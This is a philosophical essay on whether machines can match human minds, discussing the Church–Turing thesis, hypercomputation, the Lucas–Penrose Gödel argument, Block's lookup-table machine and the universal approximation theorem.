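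Searle opposed strong AI because he denied that a simulated brain would think. The philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland were much friendlier to it but made the same mistake. They wrote in 1990 that Turing's results entail that a standard computer, with the right program and enough memory and time, can compute "any rule-governed input–output function". Copeland replies that Turing's results entail the opposite. For example, no standard computer can compute the function that gives 1 for programs that eventually stop and 0 for programs that never do, even though its rule is clear. Piccinini notes that Turing machines can compute only a vanishingly small share of all the functions from one string of symbols to another.

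In an earlier paper the Churchlands had assumed "with some safety" that what the brain does is computable. Given that assumption, the thesis does imply that a Turing machine could simulate the brain. But the assumption is the point in dispute, so they needed a reason for it.

A theory that explains intelligence has to break it down into parts that are not themselves intelligent. Daniel Dennett argued in 1978 that the smallest parts must therefore do only things that "any fool can do", and that those are just the things the Church–Turing thesis covers. Piccinini agrees that the argument works for theories that describe the mind as following procedures. But a theory can also explain an ability by describing parts and how they affect one another, as physiologists explain digestion. A stomach digests a meal without intelligence and without following a list of instructions. If some of the brain's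 parts are like this, the Church–Turing thesis doesn't cover them.

None of this shows that brains are uncomputable. It shows that the evidence has to come from physics and neuroscience, not from logic.

### Deutsch's principle and the physical Church–Turing thesis

The physical Church–Turing thesis is the claim that a universal computer can simulate any physical process. If it is true and brains are physical, a universal computer can simulate a brain.

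In 1985, Stephen Wolfram and David Deutsch each proposed a version of the claim that a computer can imitate any physical process. Deutsch is a British physicist who laid the foundations of quantum computing and later argued that human intelligence is itself universal. His principle, as given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that a universal computing machine operating by finite means can perfectly simulate every finitely realisable physical system. He presented this as a better-defined version of what Turing had said. Copeland, who wrote the encyclopedia's entry, objects that it is a completely different claim, since Turing's thesis was about human calculation and Deutsch's is about everything physical.

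Deutsch knew that his principle is false if the universal computer is a Turing machine and physics is classical. A Turing machine has only separate states, so it cannot perfectly simulate a classical particle, which can be at any point on a continuous line. He therefore described a universal quantum computer and stated, without proof, that it could perfectly simulate every finite physical system. A version of the principle for ordinary computers replaces "perfectly" with "to any specified degree of accuracy".

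Piccinini points out that if any approximation will do, however bad, then a computer can trivially approximate every physical system. By that standard, a program that prints "cloudy" every day simulates the weather. The thesis that a computer can simulate any physical process is substantive only if it specifies how close the simulation must be.

A good deal of evidence suggests that a digital computer can imitate any physical process, brains included. Scientists simulate stars, storms and networks of neurons by writing down equations for how the system changes, calculating its state a short time later, and repeating the calculation. As far as anyone knows, every computer built so far, including quantum computers, computes only functions that a Turing machine can also compute. Robin Gandy, a logician who worked with Turing, proved in 1980 that a Turing machine can calculate the behaviour of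 any mechanism that meets four conditions. These include a minimum size for the mechanism's parts and, as in relativity, a maximum speed for signals between them. But Gandy's proof excludes continuous systems, and critics have found discrete ones that it does not cover.

Piccinini separates a modest version of the thesis from a bold one. The modest version says that no physical computing system can compute anything that a Turing machine cannot. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on physical computation, a system computes only if a user can choose an input, read the output, repeat the process, and say in advance what problem it is supposed to solve. The modest version is plausible, but it doesn't tell us whether a brain is such a system. The serious objections are to the bold version, which covers every physical process, brains included.

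One objection is that some physical processes are random. On the usual understanding of quantum mechanics, nothing determines exactly when a radioactive atom will decay. Suppose someone watches a radioactive sample forever and writes 1 for each second in which an atom decays and 0 for every other second. The probability that any Turing machine could produce the same endless sequence is zero, because there are far more possible sequences than Turing machines.

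Chaos also limits how well computers can approximate physical systems, because small errors grow exponentially in a chaotic system. If an error grows tenfold every day, measuring the starting state to one more decimal place keeps the forecast accurate for only one more day. Piccinini concludes that, by any demanding standard of accuracy, computers are far from able to approximate every physical system.

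These objections are strong if the aim is to predict what a particular system will do, but weaker if it is to build a machine that can do what humans do. Such a machine has to operate as well as a surgeon, for example, but it doesn't have to predict exactly what a particular surgeon would say or do at a given moment. The surgeon's own performance would have varied if a few molecules had moved differently. A computer can also take random numbers from a physical source, or imitate them. Turing remarked that an observer cannot normally tell whether a machine has a random element, because a machine that makes its choices from the digits of π looks much the same.

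A deeper objection would need a physical process, random or not, whose general pattern no Turing machine could reproduce even approximately. Some equations allow something like this. Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards showed in 1981 that the ordinary equation for waves in three dimensions can turn computable starting conditions into behaviour that is not computable. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, nobody knows whether those starting conditions are physically possible.

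Toby Cubitt and colleagues later proved that, for some model materials, determining whether there is a spectral gap is at least as hard as the halting problem. A material has a spectral gap if there is a definite step in energy above its lowest state. Cubitt admits that the models are somewhat artificial. The result also does not show that a computer can't simulate such a material. A computer can imitate every step of a program without being able to determine whether the program will ever stop, and it might similarly be able to simulate a system without being able to answer every question about it.

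The bold version of the thesis is therefore a conjecture about physics. No one has refuted it so far, at least if it allows for randomness, but experiments or new theories could. Some critics, including Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith, also deny that it applies to brains.

Piccinini also objects that if stomachs, storms and brains are all computable, computability does not explain why brains think and stomachs do not. Searle makes a similar objection to calling everything a digital computer. Piccinini's objection is fair if the thesis is used as a theory of the mind, but we don't need such a theory to know whether a computer could match human abilities. It could if it simulated the brain closely and quickly enough, whether or not it could also simulate stomachs.

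Even if a digital computer can imitate a process, it may be too slow to be useful. The extended Church–Turing thesis is the stronger claim that a Turing machine is at most polynomially slower than any other device. This means that if another device needs T steps, a Turing machine needs at most about Tᵏ, where k is a fixed number for each problem. With k = 3, a thousand steps could become a billion. Researchers disagree about whether quantum computers refute this claim. Even if it is true, a simulated surgeon could be too slow to meet Turing's condition about speed.

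### Machines that are not Turing machines

If the physical thesis is false, humans might be machines that no digital computer can imitate. Those whom Copeland calls wide mechanists allow for this. They believe that the mind is a law-governed machine but leave open which kind. Narrow mechanists add that it is equivalent to a Turing machine, or at least that a Turing machine could simulate it. People who conclude that computers can do what humans do because humans are machines usually assume narrow mechanism without saying so.

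Copeland illustrates the difference with O-machines, which Turing described in his 1938 doctoral thesis, supervised by Church. An O-machine is a Turing machine with at least one extra basic operation, which an "oracle" carries out. Suppose the oracle can determine whether a program would stop on a given input. The machine writes a description of the program and its input on the tape, marks the beginning and end with a special symbol, and enters a state that calls the oracle. The oracle puts the machine into one state if the program would stop and another if it would not, and the machine continues following its table of rules.

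Apart from its oracle, an O-machine is an ordinary machine that works on symbols, one step at a time, under the control of a finite program. But it can compute functions that no Turing machine can, so it is wrong to say that a Turing machine can imitate anything that works in precise steps.

Turing did not explain how an oracle might work, and said only that it could not be a machine. That remark need not count against wide mechanism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Turing often used "machine" to mean a Turing machine, which an oracle cannot be. He introduced O-machines to classify mathematical problems by difficulty, not as a theory of the brain.

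Copeland suggests that the brain could be an O-machine, or something that an O-machine could simulate but no Turing machine could. He points out that Searle's Chinese room would not refute the first suggestion, because the man in the room works by hand and nobody can do an oracle's work by hand. Piccinini adds that the brain may work without computing anything, a possibility he thinks fits much of modern neuroscience better. That would also be a form of wide mechanism.

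There is no evidence that any physical process acts as an oracle, in the brain or elsewhere. Copeland grants that the idea may be science fiction. The usual proposals for building a hypercomputer, meaning a device that computes what no Turing machine can, need resources that nobody has:

- An accelerating Turing machine takes one second over its first step, half a second over its second, a quarter over its third, and so on, so it finishes infinitely many steps within two seconds. To solve a halting problem, it writes 0, runs the program, and changes the 0 to 1 if the program stops. Nobody knows how to build one. A machine that kept building smaller and faster copies of itself would have the same effect under Newton's laws, but real matter consists of atoms, which set a limit on how small the copies can be.
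- A relativistic computer would exploit a region of curved space and time, perhaps near a huge rotating black hole. A machine there could run for ever while a traveller on another path waited only a finite time for its answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports two objections: a machine that runs for ever is certain to break down at some point, and the nearest suitable black hole is probably out of reach.
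- Some theoretical neural networks can compute anything at all if the strengths of their connections are exact real numbers with infinitely many digits. To build one that beats a Turing machine, engineers would need to set a connection to an uncomputable number with unlimited precision, so they would already need the power that the network was supposed to provide.

Real neurons are too noisy to compute the way the neural networks do, though these may look like the most promising case for brains because brains are also networks. The noise would swamp everything after the first few digits. Piccinini sees little reason to believe that brains, which are fairly small objects at ordinary temperatures, have access to the exotic physics in the other proposals. The physicist Roger Penrose has argued from a theorem in logic that brains must go beyond Turing machines in some way, but he has not identified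 a physical process known to do so.

An oracle would be hard to detect from people's behavior, because any finite record of someone's answers is consistent with some Turing machine. The evidence would have to come from a well-tested physical theory. Narrow mechanism is unproven, but for now it is more likely to be true.

If the brain contained an oracle, digital computers might never match it, but other artefacts still could. Engineers who understood the physical process could try to build a device that uses it. Wide mechanism is therefore a problem for the claim that a digital computer could do everything a human can, but much less of one for the claim that some artefact could.

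### Von Neumann's challenge

The mathematician John von Neumann is supposed to have said that if you told him precisely what a machine cannot do, he could always make a machine that does it.

The source for the remark is the American physicist E. T. Jaynes. In "The Thinking Computer", a section of *Probability Theory*, Jaynes (1996) recalls hearing von Neumann make it at a talk in Princeton in 1948, in reply to someone in the audience who had said that a mere machine can't really think. The exact wording therefore depends on one listener's memory, in a book published long after the talk.

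Von Neumann did publish something similar. In a lecture given in California in September 1948 and printed in 1951, he said that a suitable finite neural network could realise anything that "can be completely and unambiguously put into words". He relied on a result about networks of simple artificial neurons, which Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts had described in 1943. Piccinini calls the passage perhaps the earliest example of the Church–Turing fallacy. He allows that the argument is sound on another reading, but then it assumes that the brain computes.

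The challenge fails if taken literally, because the halting problem is precisely described and no computer can solve it. Von Neumann knew Turing's work, so he presumably didn't mean to deny this. The question from the audience was about people, and he may have meant only that a machine can do any precisely described thing that a human can do. The halting problem is not a counterexample to that, because nobody has shown that humans can solve it either.

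The strength of von Neumann's challenge depends on what counts as telling him "precisely" what a machine cannot do. If the critic has to list every step, the list is already a program, or very nearly one. Von Neumann can build a machine that follows it, but he would only be promising to run somebody else's program. The triviality charge then applies again, because this meaning of "precisely" makes the challenge trivial, just as the meaning given to "machine" did in the argument that humans are machines.

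The critic might instead describe only what counts as success. For example, the critic could ask for a list with the same numbers as the original, none larger than the next, without explaining how to sort them. A machine could still do the job by trying every possible order and checking each one. Ten numbers have 3,628,800 possible orders and twenty have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸, so this is a very slow way to sort, but it eventually works. The same method works for any task where a written answer exists and a machine can check whether an answer is right. It doesn't work for the halting problem, because no machine can check every claim that a program will run forever.

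So on one reading von Neumann's claim is both true and interesting, if we ignore how long the machine takes. But that reading covers few of the abilities people have in mind when they say that machines can't really think. Nobody can write down a mechanical test for whether a joke is funny or whether a friend feels comforted. Under von Neumann's challenge, this counts as the critic's failure, but being unable to say exactly what comforting a friend consists of doesn't show that a machine can do it.

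Engineers also don't need an exact description of a task before they start. Today's language models learned from examples, and they can write jokes, some of them good, although nobody gave their makers a precise definition of a joke.

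## Gödel's theorem and the claim that human reasoning exceeds any machine

In 1961 the British philosopher John Lucas argued that a human mind can do something no machine can, and he described it precisely, as von Neumann had asked. His example comes from a theorem about arithmetic that the logician Kurt Gödel published in 1931. Roger Penrose later used the same theorem to argue that the brain must depend on a kind of physics that no computer can simulate.

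### The incompleteness theorems

A formal system is a list of axioms, or starting assumptions, with rules for deriving further statements from them. The rules must be exact enough that a computer could check whether a given text is a correct proof. The system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. The first incompleteness theorem, as stated in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems*, is that any consistent formal system capable of a certain amount of arithmetic has statements in its language that it can neither prove nor disprove.

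Gödel found such a statement by turning text into numbers. Suppose the symbol 0 has the code 1 and the symbol = has the code 2. The formula 0 = 0 then has the codes 1, 2, 1. Raising the first three prime numbers to those powers and multiplying the results gives 2¹ × 3² × 5¹ = 90, and factorising 90 recovers the formula. A proof is a longer text, so it has a number too. The system can therefore express "x is the number of a proof of the formula numbered y", because this is a statement about numbers.

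Gödel then constructed a sentence, usually called G, which means "no number is the number of a proof of G", or in other words "this system cannot prove G". Suppose the system could prove G. The proof would have a number, and the system could confirm this by calculation, so it would also prove that G has a proof. But that is the negation of G, and a consistent system cannot prove both. So if the system is consistent, it cannot prove G. Since this is exactly what G means, G is true. (Gödel needed a slightly stronger assumption to show that the system cannot disprove G either. Barkley Rosser later found a similar sentence for which consistency is enough.)

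The system can carry out most of this reasoning itself, and so can prove "if this system is consistent, then G". If it could also prove its own consistency, it could derive G, which we have just seen it cannot do. So a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency, which is the second incompleteness theorem.

### Lucas's argument

Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, argued roughly as follows:

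1. Every machine is a physical version of a formal system, and the statements it can produce as true are that system's theorems.
2. If the machine is consistent and can do simple arithmetic, it cannot produce its own Gödel sentence as true.
3. A human mind can see that this sentence is true.
4. So for every such machine there is something that a mind can do and the machine cannot, and no machine is a complete model of the mind.

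Lucas supported the first premise by pointing out that a machine has a finite number of types of operation and built-in assumptions. Given enough time and paper, someone could write down everything it does, and the result would be a formal proof. Adding a random element makes no difference if it only chooses between steps that the rules allow.

Lucas expected machines to outdo people in many ways, and thought that engineers would be able to simulate any particular piece of mind-like behaviour. He denied only that one machine could simulate every piece, so he accepted something like the many-machines claim but rejected the one-machine claim. He saw no contradiction in this, just as there is none in saying that every number has a larger one but no number is larger than all the others.

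Trying to repair the machine by adding G to its axioms produces a different machine with a Gödel sentence of its own. An engineer could program the machine to keep adding its latest Gödel sentence forever. Lucas replied that a finite rule generates even this endless supply of axioms, so Gödel's method applies to the enlarged system as well.

### Whether people can see what the machine cannot prove

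Some critics attack the premise that every machine is a formal system. A Turing machine writes symbols, and somebody has to decide which of them count as assertions. A chess program, for example, outputs no theorems. Daniel Dennett made a similar complaint about people, who joke, make slips of the tongue and talk nonsense rather than just uttering theorems. Lucas answered that people can also produce truths of arithmetic, so an adequate model of a person must be able to produce them too. His answer seems fair, at least for a machine meant to match a mathematician.

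The premise that a human mind can see the truth of the Gödel sentence is much weaker. Turing had challenged it in 1950, under the heading "The Mathematical Objection", using his own theorem, which is directly about machines. If a machine is asked, "Will the machine described as follows ever answer 'Yes' to any question?", and the description is related in a certain way to that machine, it will answer wrongly or never answer. Turing granted that catching a machine out like this gives people a genuine feeling of superiority, but he thought they gave too many wrong answers themselves to be very pleased about it. His main reply was that nobody had proved the human intellect to be free of such limits.

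Lucas replied to Turing's remark that each such triumph is over only one machine. He said he was asking only whether minds and machines are the same, not whether minds are better, and that one difference is enough to settle this. He was right about that, but his point doesn't supply the missing proof.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem* describes an example of a human limit that C. H. Whiteley gave in 1962. His example was the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula." Lucas would contradict himself by asserting it, so it is true. Everybody else can assert it consistently, but it would be odd to conclude that they have a mental power Lucas lacked.

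A more serious problem is that Gödel's theorem establishes only that G is true if the system is consistent, and the machine can prove that too. To outdo the machine, a person has to know that the system is consistent. This may be possible for a small, familiar system. Most mathematicians are confident that ordinary arithmetic is consistent, and Gerhard Gentzen proved it with principles from outside the system. But a program that could match all of a mathematician's reasoning would be enormously complicated, and reading it might not reveal whether it contains a contradiction. Guessing that it is consistent is risky, because an inconsistent system proves everything, including G, and in that case G is false.

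Lucas replied that a machine equivalent to a person would have to be consistent because people are. He regarded their contradictions as mistakes, since people withdraw one of the two statements when they notice the conflict. A formal system can derive any statement from a contradiction, but sane people will not assert just anything. He added that we have to assume our own consistency to think at all.

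This shows that people try to be consistent, but the argument requires that they actually are. Lucas himself mentioned early set theory, which rested on common-sense ideas about collections and turned out to be contradictory. An assumption can also be necessary for thought and still be false.

*Provability of Consistency* (November 2026) argues that Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers, can verify its own consistency in a different sense from Gödel's, one that concerns the derivations it actually produces. Machines would then face no logical barrier to checking their own reasoning, which would call into question the contrast between minds and machines. The paper grants that the system still cannot prove the single sentence Gödel used to express its consistency. So even if the paper is right, Lucas can still point to a sentence that the machine cannot prove.

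### A machine that cannot tell which machine it is

In *God, the Devil, and Gödel*, first published in 1967, the American philosopher Paul Benacerraf (2003) imagines a machine called Maud. Neither Maud nor Lucas can prove her Gödel sentence from her axioms by her rules. Lucas can argue informally that the sentence is true, but nothing in Gödel's work rules out Maud doing the same. Lucas later objected that everything Maud does follows from her program and so belongs to some formal system. But this would be a larger system than the one he started with, and he would have to know that it is consistent too.

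Benacerraf then rebuilt Lucas's argument to see what it does prove. Take a mathematician and a machine, and suppose that:

- the mathematician can prove that the machine is able to do arithmetic;
- she can prove that everything the machine proves, she can prove too;
- the machine can prove everything that she can.

Assume also, as Lucas did, that she proves only truths. Her results are therefore consistent, and she can prove this by giving the same argument. Since she can also prove that the machine's results are among her own, she can prove that the machine is consistent. But the machine can prove everything she can, so it can prove its own consistency. By the second incompleteness theorem, the machine must then be inconsistent. Its results are among hers, so hers are inconsistent too, which contradicts the assumption that she proves only truths.

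At least one of the suppositions must therefore be false. Lucas would say that no machine can prove everything the mathematician can. Benacerraf pointed out that she may equally well be a machine whose program is too complicated for her to establish these facts about it. Gödel's method requires the text of the program, so someone with only a sealed machine and a record of its output cannot construct the Gödel sentence. A person who looks inward is perhaps in much the same position. Benacerraf concluded that if he is a Turing machine, he may be unable to find out which one.

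In *Satan stultified*, a reply first published in 1968, Lucas (2003) said that Benacerraf had mistaken the form of his argument. He had meant it as a challenge to anyone who claims that he is a machine, and never as a single proof. Lucas asks, "Which machine?", and once his opponent specifies one, he works out its Gödel sentence. An inconsistent machine could not be equivalent to him, so his opponent has already conceded that the machine is consistent, and Lucas doesn't have to prove it. If the opponent refuses to specify a machine, Lucas considered the claim too empty to be worth holding. He also thought it close to contradictory to insist that he is some machine when he can argue, for each machine, that he is not that one.

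Lucas's challenge works against an opponent who names a machine and vouches for its consistency. But Lucas is then relying on the opponent's assurance, and a machine that accepted the same assurance could also derive its Gödel sentence. Lucas would object, correctly, that accepting it makes this a new machine with a new Gödel sentence. But Lucas has also changed, because he has learned from his opponent that the original machine is consistent, which he could not establish alone.

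A bigger difficulty for Lucas is showing that he differs from every machine. To do this, he must be able to check, for any program, whether what it proves is true. No algorithm can do this for all programs, so Lucas can claim to do it only if he is already more than a machine, which is what he set out to show. If he is in fact a program that he cannot check, he cannot show that he differs from that program. The claim that he is a machine has content even if it doesn't specify which one, just as people had particular genomes before anybody could read them.

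### Gödel's own conclusion

Gödel was more cautious than Lucas. In a 1951 lecture quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he said that either the human mind "infinitely surpasses the powers of any finite machine" or there are absolutely unsolvable Diophantine problems. Diophantine problems are about whether equations have whole-number solutions, and "absolutely unsolvable" means that no human proof could ever settle them.

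Suppose that some machine can prove exactly the mathematics that human minds could ever prove, and that all of it is true. Logicians can translate the statement that this machine is consistent into a problem about equations. The statement is true, but the machine cannot prove it. Humans therefore cannot prove it either, which makes the problem absolutely unsolvable. So anyone who holds that there are no absolutely unsolvable problems must conclude that no such machine exists.

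Lucas needs to show that the mind surpasses every machine, whereas Gödel's "either … or" allows that people have limits of their own. Lucas later argued that Gödel clearly believed there were no absolutely unsolvable problems. Perhaps he did, but the theorem does not rule out such problems. The logician Solomon Feferman, in *Gödel’s incompleteness theorems, free will and mathematical thought*, includes Gödel among those who argued that the mind is not mechanical, but "with some caveats".

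Even the weaker conclusion may be too strong. *The Problematic Nature of Gödel's Disjunctions* (2020) disputes Gödel's description of it as a mathematically established fact, arguing that no theorem implies anything about human minds without assumptions from outside mathematics. The reasoning above relies on such assumptions when it treats "what human minds could ever prove" as a definite collection and takes everything in it to be true. Lucas accepted the general point when Benacerraf made it against him.

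### What Penrose adds

Penrose defended an argument much like Lucas's in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and a new one in *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, following a summary by Chalmers, gives the later version in steps that come down to these:

1. Suppose that a formal system F captures all my reasoning.
2. I know that my reasoning is sound, meaning that it leads only to truths. So F is sound, and so is F′, which is F with the added statement that I am F.
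3. I can therefore see that the Gödel sentence of F′ is true.
4. F′ cannot prove that sentence.
5. But if I am F, then F′ captures what I can conclude, so it can prove the sentence after all. This is a contradiction, so no formal system captures my reasoning.

This version has an advantage over Lucas's because nobody has to inspect a program and judge whether it is consistent. It relies instead on the reasoner knowing that their own reasoning is sound. Chalmers thought this was also its weakest point, and argued that claiming to know one's own soundness leads to a contradiction.

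The history of mathematics gives another reason for doubt. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough for any map, and eleven years passed before Percy Heawood showed that it was wrong. The computer scientist Drew McDermott used this case against Penrose. Penrose answered that mathematicians can correct such mistakes, and that only what they regard as "unassailably" true has to be sound. McDermott found this too vague, and it is hard to see how anyone in 1885 could have told that Kempe's proof did not belong among the unassailable results.

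Penrose also concludes that some physical process in the brain must be non-computable, because he thinks that the brain is physical and that no computation can reproduce mathematical understanding. He expects to find this process in quantum effects in microtubules, tiny protein tubes inside cells. He considers existing quantum theory insufficient and believes that a scientific account of consciousness will require a much deeper understanding of space, time and their laws.

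Physicists have mostly been sceptical. Nautilus' *Roger Penrose on Why Consciousness Does Not Compute* reports Max Tegmark's calculation that quantum effects in microtubules would break down after 100 quadrillionths of a second. Tegmark wrote that to use them, he would have to think ten trillion thoughts a second. Stanley Klein objected that the brain is too warm and its proteins too floppy for such effects, and that Penrose accepts that neurons fire in the ordinary, non-quantum way. These objections don't refute the argument from Gödel, but McDermott and Chalmers both pointed out that this argument provides most of the reason to believe in Penrose's physics.

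If Penrose is right about everything, the brain may be something like an O-machine, and digital computers cannot match human mathematicians. An artefact that used the same physics as the brain might still match them.

Lucas similarly allowed that a very complicated system of valves and relays might begin to have a mind of its own and answer the Gödel question correctly. But then, he wrote, "it would cease to be a machine, within the meaning of the act", and its builder would have created a mind, much as parents do. This concession exposes Lucas to a triviality charge of his own, because if anything that passes the test is by definition not a machine, no machine can pass it.

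### The argument in 2025 and 2026

Penrose has not abandoned his argument. *Un article de Google DeepMind soutient que les LLM ne seront jamais* (2026), a French trade-press article, quotes him as saying that Gödel's theorem destroys the most important myth about AI and that AI will never be conscious. He again argues that consciousness goes beyond computable physics in *Are Quantum & Consciousness Connected?*, a 2024 talk that the Foundational Questions Institute (FQxI) posted in November 2026. These claims concern what machines can experience, but a machine might do everything a mathematician does without experiencing anything.

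In *LLMs and self-referentiality*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) says that most experts reject the argument. He rejects it too, but allows that Penrose could still be right about consciousness. Martin Davis, the logician who named the halting problem, believed that the mind is a machine but did not think logic could settle the matter. *Martin Davis* (2025), a survey of his work, quotes him as saying that Gödel's theorem "has nothing decisive to contribute to the discussion". Researchers also apply Gödel's ideas to AI without drawing Lucas's conclusion. *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* (2025) looks for limits like Gödel's on AI systems, but does not aim to show that people can reason in ways that AI cannot.

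In 2026 AI systems proved conjectures that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, and proof-checking programs confirmed the proofs. This is strong evidence against the belief that mathematical discovery needs a human. It also weakens the motivation for Penrose's physics, because the systems run on ordinary digital chips. But it doesn't affect the logic of Lucas's argument, since he never said that machines could not prove hard theorems. A proof that a checking program accepts is a proof in a formal system, and if that system is consistent, it still cannot prove its own Gödel sentence.

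Today's language models make Maud less hypothetical. Aaronson observes that they can discuss Gödel's theorem better than most people, although nobody had to build in a special capacity for self-reference. Given a formal system, such a model can explain why the Gödel sentence is true if the system is consistent, which is as far as a human with the same knowledge of the system can get.

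## Why a matching program always exists on paper, and why that settles little

Lucas and Penrose argued about everything a mathematician could prove with unlimited time. But people live for a limited time, and over any limited time there is a program that behaves exactly as a given person would, even if the brain uses physics that no computer can simulate. This is a second way to make the claim about machines trivially true, and it depends on a loose sense of "can" rather than of "machine".

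### The lookup table

Human senses have limited precision, so in any one second a person could tell apart only finitely many combinations of sights, sounds and touches. The person could also make only finitely many distinguishable movements in that second, and a life lasts a finite number of seconds. The number of possible lives is therefore enormous but finite, and in principle someone could list them all in a table.

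Each row of the table would describe everything that has happened to the person up to some moment, followed by what the person would do next. A row needs the whole history because people have memories. The right answer to "What did I just ask you?", for example, depends on the previous question. A creature that only ever hears beeps and buzzes, and dies after the third sound, would need 14 rows: two for the first sound, four for the possible pairs and eight for the possible triples.

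A computer could use such a table by adding each new event to its record of the past, finding the row that matches the record, and producing the response in that row. It would need a robot body to carry out the movements. If the person might act differently in the same circumstances, a row could list several responses with their probabilities.

Chalmers objected that Putnam's rock matched only one run of a program. That objection does not apply to the table, which has a row for every history that might have occurred.

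The table also supports a stronger claim than the argument that humans are machines does, because its rows don't all have to describe the same person. Each row could record what the best human at that task would do. A single machine using the table would then equal the best surgeon, the best violinist and the best chess player.

How the brain works makes no difference either. A Turing machine can have a rule for every row of a finite table, so it could match a person with an oracle in their head for as long as that person lived. Maguire, Moser and Maguire (2020), in *Are people smarter than machines?*, prove something similar about a sealed box that answers yes or no to every question. Suppose an observer asks finitely many questions and concludes that the box computes a certain function. Another box could give the same answers to those questions but a wrong answer to one the observer never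 asked, and the observer would mistakenly reach the same verdict about it. So no finite series of questions can reliably distinguish a box containing an oracle from an ordinary Turing machine. Maguire and colleagues conclude that philosophers should stop debating general intelligence and ask how useful machines can be at particular tasks.

### Block's conversation machine

The American philosopher Ned Block's 1981 paper *Psychologism and Behaviorism* describes a machine that holds typed conversations by looking up its replies in a table. Its programmers first list every possible conversation up to a fixed length and keep those in which the machine's side makes sense. When someone types a line, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with everything typed so far and types the next line of it. To give the machine a consistent personality, the programmers could write down what one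 particular person, such as somebody's Aunt Bubbles in Block's example, would say at each point.

The size of the table is easy to work out. Suppose that a conversation has 1,000 characters, which is fewer than 200 English words, and that the keyboard has 30 symbols: 26 letters, a space and three punctuation marks. With 30 choices for each character, the number of possible histories is

30¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 10¹⁴⁷⁷

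because 30 is about 10 to the power 1.477. The observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. Even if a single atom could store a whole conversation, there would not be enough atoms for conversations of 55 characters.

Most of these histories are gibberish. In 1951 the mathematician Claude Shannon estimated that a letter of ordinary English carries about one bit of information, which would leave about 2¹⁰⁰⁰, or 10³⁰¹, sensible conversations, still far too many to store. A table for a whole life would be much larger. Even if a person received only one yes-or-no signal per second for 80 years, the number of possible histories would have about 760 million digits.

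Block wanted to refute the view that intelligence is just the capacity to give sensible replies. A logically possible counterexample was enough for that, and he did not expect anyone to build the machine. He thought it would be about as intelligent as a toaster, because all the intelligence in its answers came from the programmers.

The table also gives no reason to expect that computers will match people, because whoever fills it in must already know what a sensible person would say in every situation. The table only records human ability. Similarly, the machine in von Neumann's challenge follows the critic's list of steps and adds nothing to it.

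### Adding resource limits

In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, Aaronson argues that debates about what machines can do need to take account of computational complexity, the study of how the time and memory a task requires grow with its size. With no limit on time or memory, a lookup table could hold a human conversation of any given length. Sceptics must therefore mean either that no program of a feasible size and speed could do it, or that a program that did it would still not think. The claim about feasible programs could turn out to be true or false, because the possibility of a lookup table with unlimited resources does not settle it.

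Addition shows the difference a limit makes. A table of the sums of all pairs of twenty-digit numbers would need about 10⁴⁰ rows. A schoolchild who knows the sums of single digits and a rule for carrying can add any of these pairs in a minute or two. If a pocket-sized device gets all such sums right, it can't be using a table, so it must exploit some pattern in the problem. In the same way, if a computer that fits in a building can talk sensibly for an hour about whatever people ask, it is not Block's machine.

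This partly answers Maguire and colleagues. If observers know that a box is far too small to hold a table of answers, its correct answers are evidence that it uses a general method. A general method is likely to work on new questions too, though it is always possible that the box will get the next one wrong.

Aaronson's approach also applies to the claim that a rock or a waterfall runs every program. Suppose somebody says that a waterfall plays chess because a code can translate its splashes into good moves. If the translation takes as much computing as choosing the moves without the waterfall, the waterfall has contributed nothing.

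### Neural networks that can approximate any function

Defenders of universality also appeal to a theorem about neural networks. A neural network passes numbers through layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds the results, and applies a fixed function to the total. In 1989 George Cybenko, and separately Kurt Hornik, Maxwell Stinchcombe and Halbert White, proved that a network with one layer of such units between input and output can approximate any continuous function, a result known as the universal approximation theorem.

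In symbols, the network computes

g(x) = C · σ(Ax + b)

where x is a list of input numbers. The weights in A and b turn x into k totals, one for each unit in the middle layer. The function σ acts on each total, and the weights in C combine the results into the output. Suppose that σ is continuous and is not a polynomial. Then for any continuous function f on a closed and bounded region K, and any margin of error ε greater than zero, there are a number of units k and weights A, b and C such that

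‖f(x) − g(x)‖ < ε for every x in K.

However small the allowed error, some network approximates the function to within that error everywhere in the region. If intelligent behaviour is a continuous function from what a person senses to what the person does, then some network approximates it as closely as anyone likes.

A small case shows how this can work. Let σ leave positive numbers unchanged and turn negative numbers into 0, as many modern networks do. Three units can then compute

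σ(x + 1) − 2σ(x) + σ(x − 1).

This function is 0 when x is −1 or less, rises in a straight line to 1 at x = 0, then falls in a straight line to 0 at x = 1 and stays there, so its graph is shaped like a tent. A network can approximate any curve with a series of short straight lines by placing tents of different heights side by side. Halving the error requires more and narrower tents.

A network built this way is much like a lookup table that fills in the gaps between its rows, and it grows in the same way. Ten tents may be enough for a function of one number, but a grid with ten points in each direction has 100 points for two inputs and 10ᵈ for d inputs. A black-and-white photograph of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 inputs, so its grid would have 10⁷⁸⁴ points. Networks that recognise photographs are far smaller because photographs have structure that the networks can exploit. The theorem does not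 guarantee that human behaviour has enough such structure, because it sets no limit on k.

It also gives no guarantee outside the region K. A network of the kind described above can follow a wave closely from 0 to 100, but its output always becomes a straight line far enough outside that range.

*Why machines will still not rule the world* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2026), which argues that AGI is impossible, raises the problem of the region and two others. One is that the theorem shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training on finite data will find them. Training usually starts from random weights and adjusts them gradually to reduce the errors on a set of examples, and it may stop at poor weights or at weights that fit only those examples. The other is that the theorem assumes a fixed function to approximate, and Landgrebe and Smith don't believe human behaviour provides one. They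 do accept that what networks can represent is not the bottleneck.

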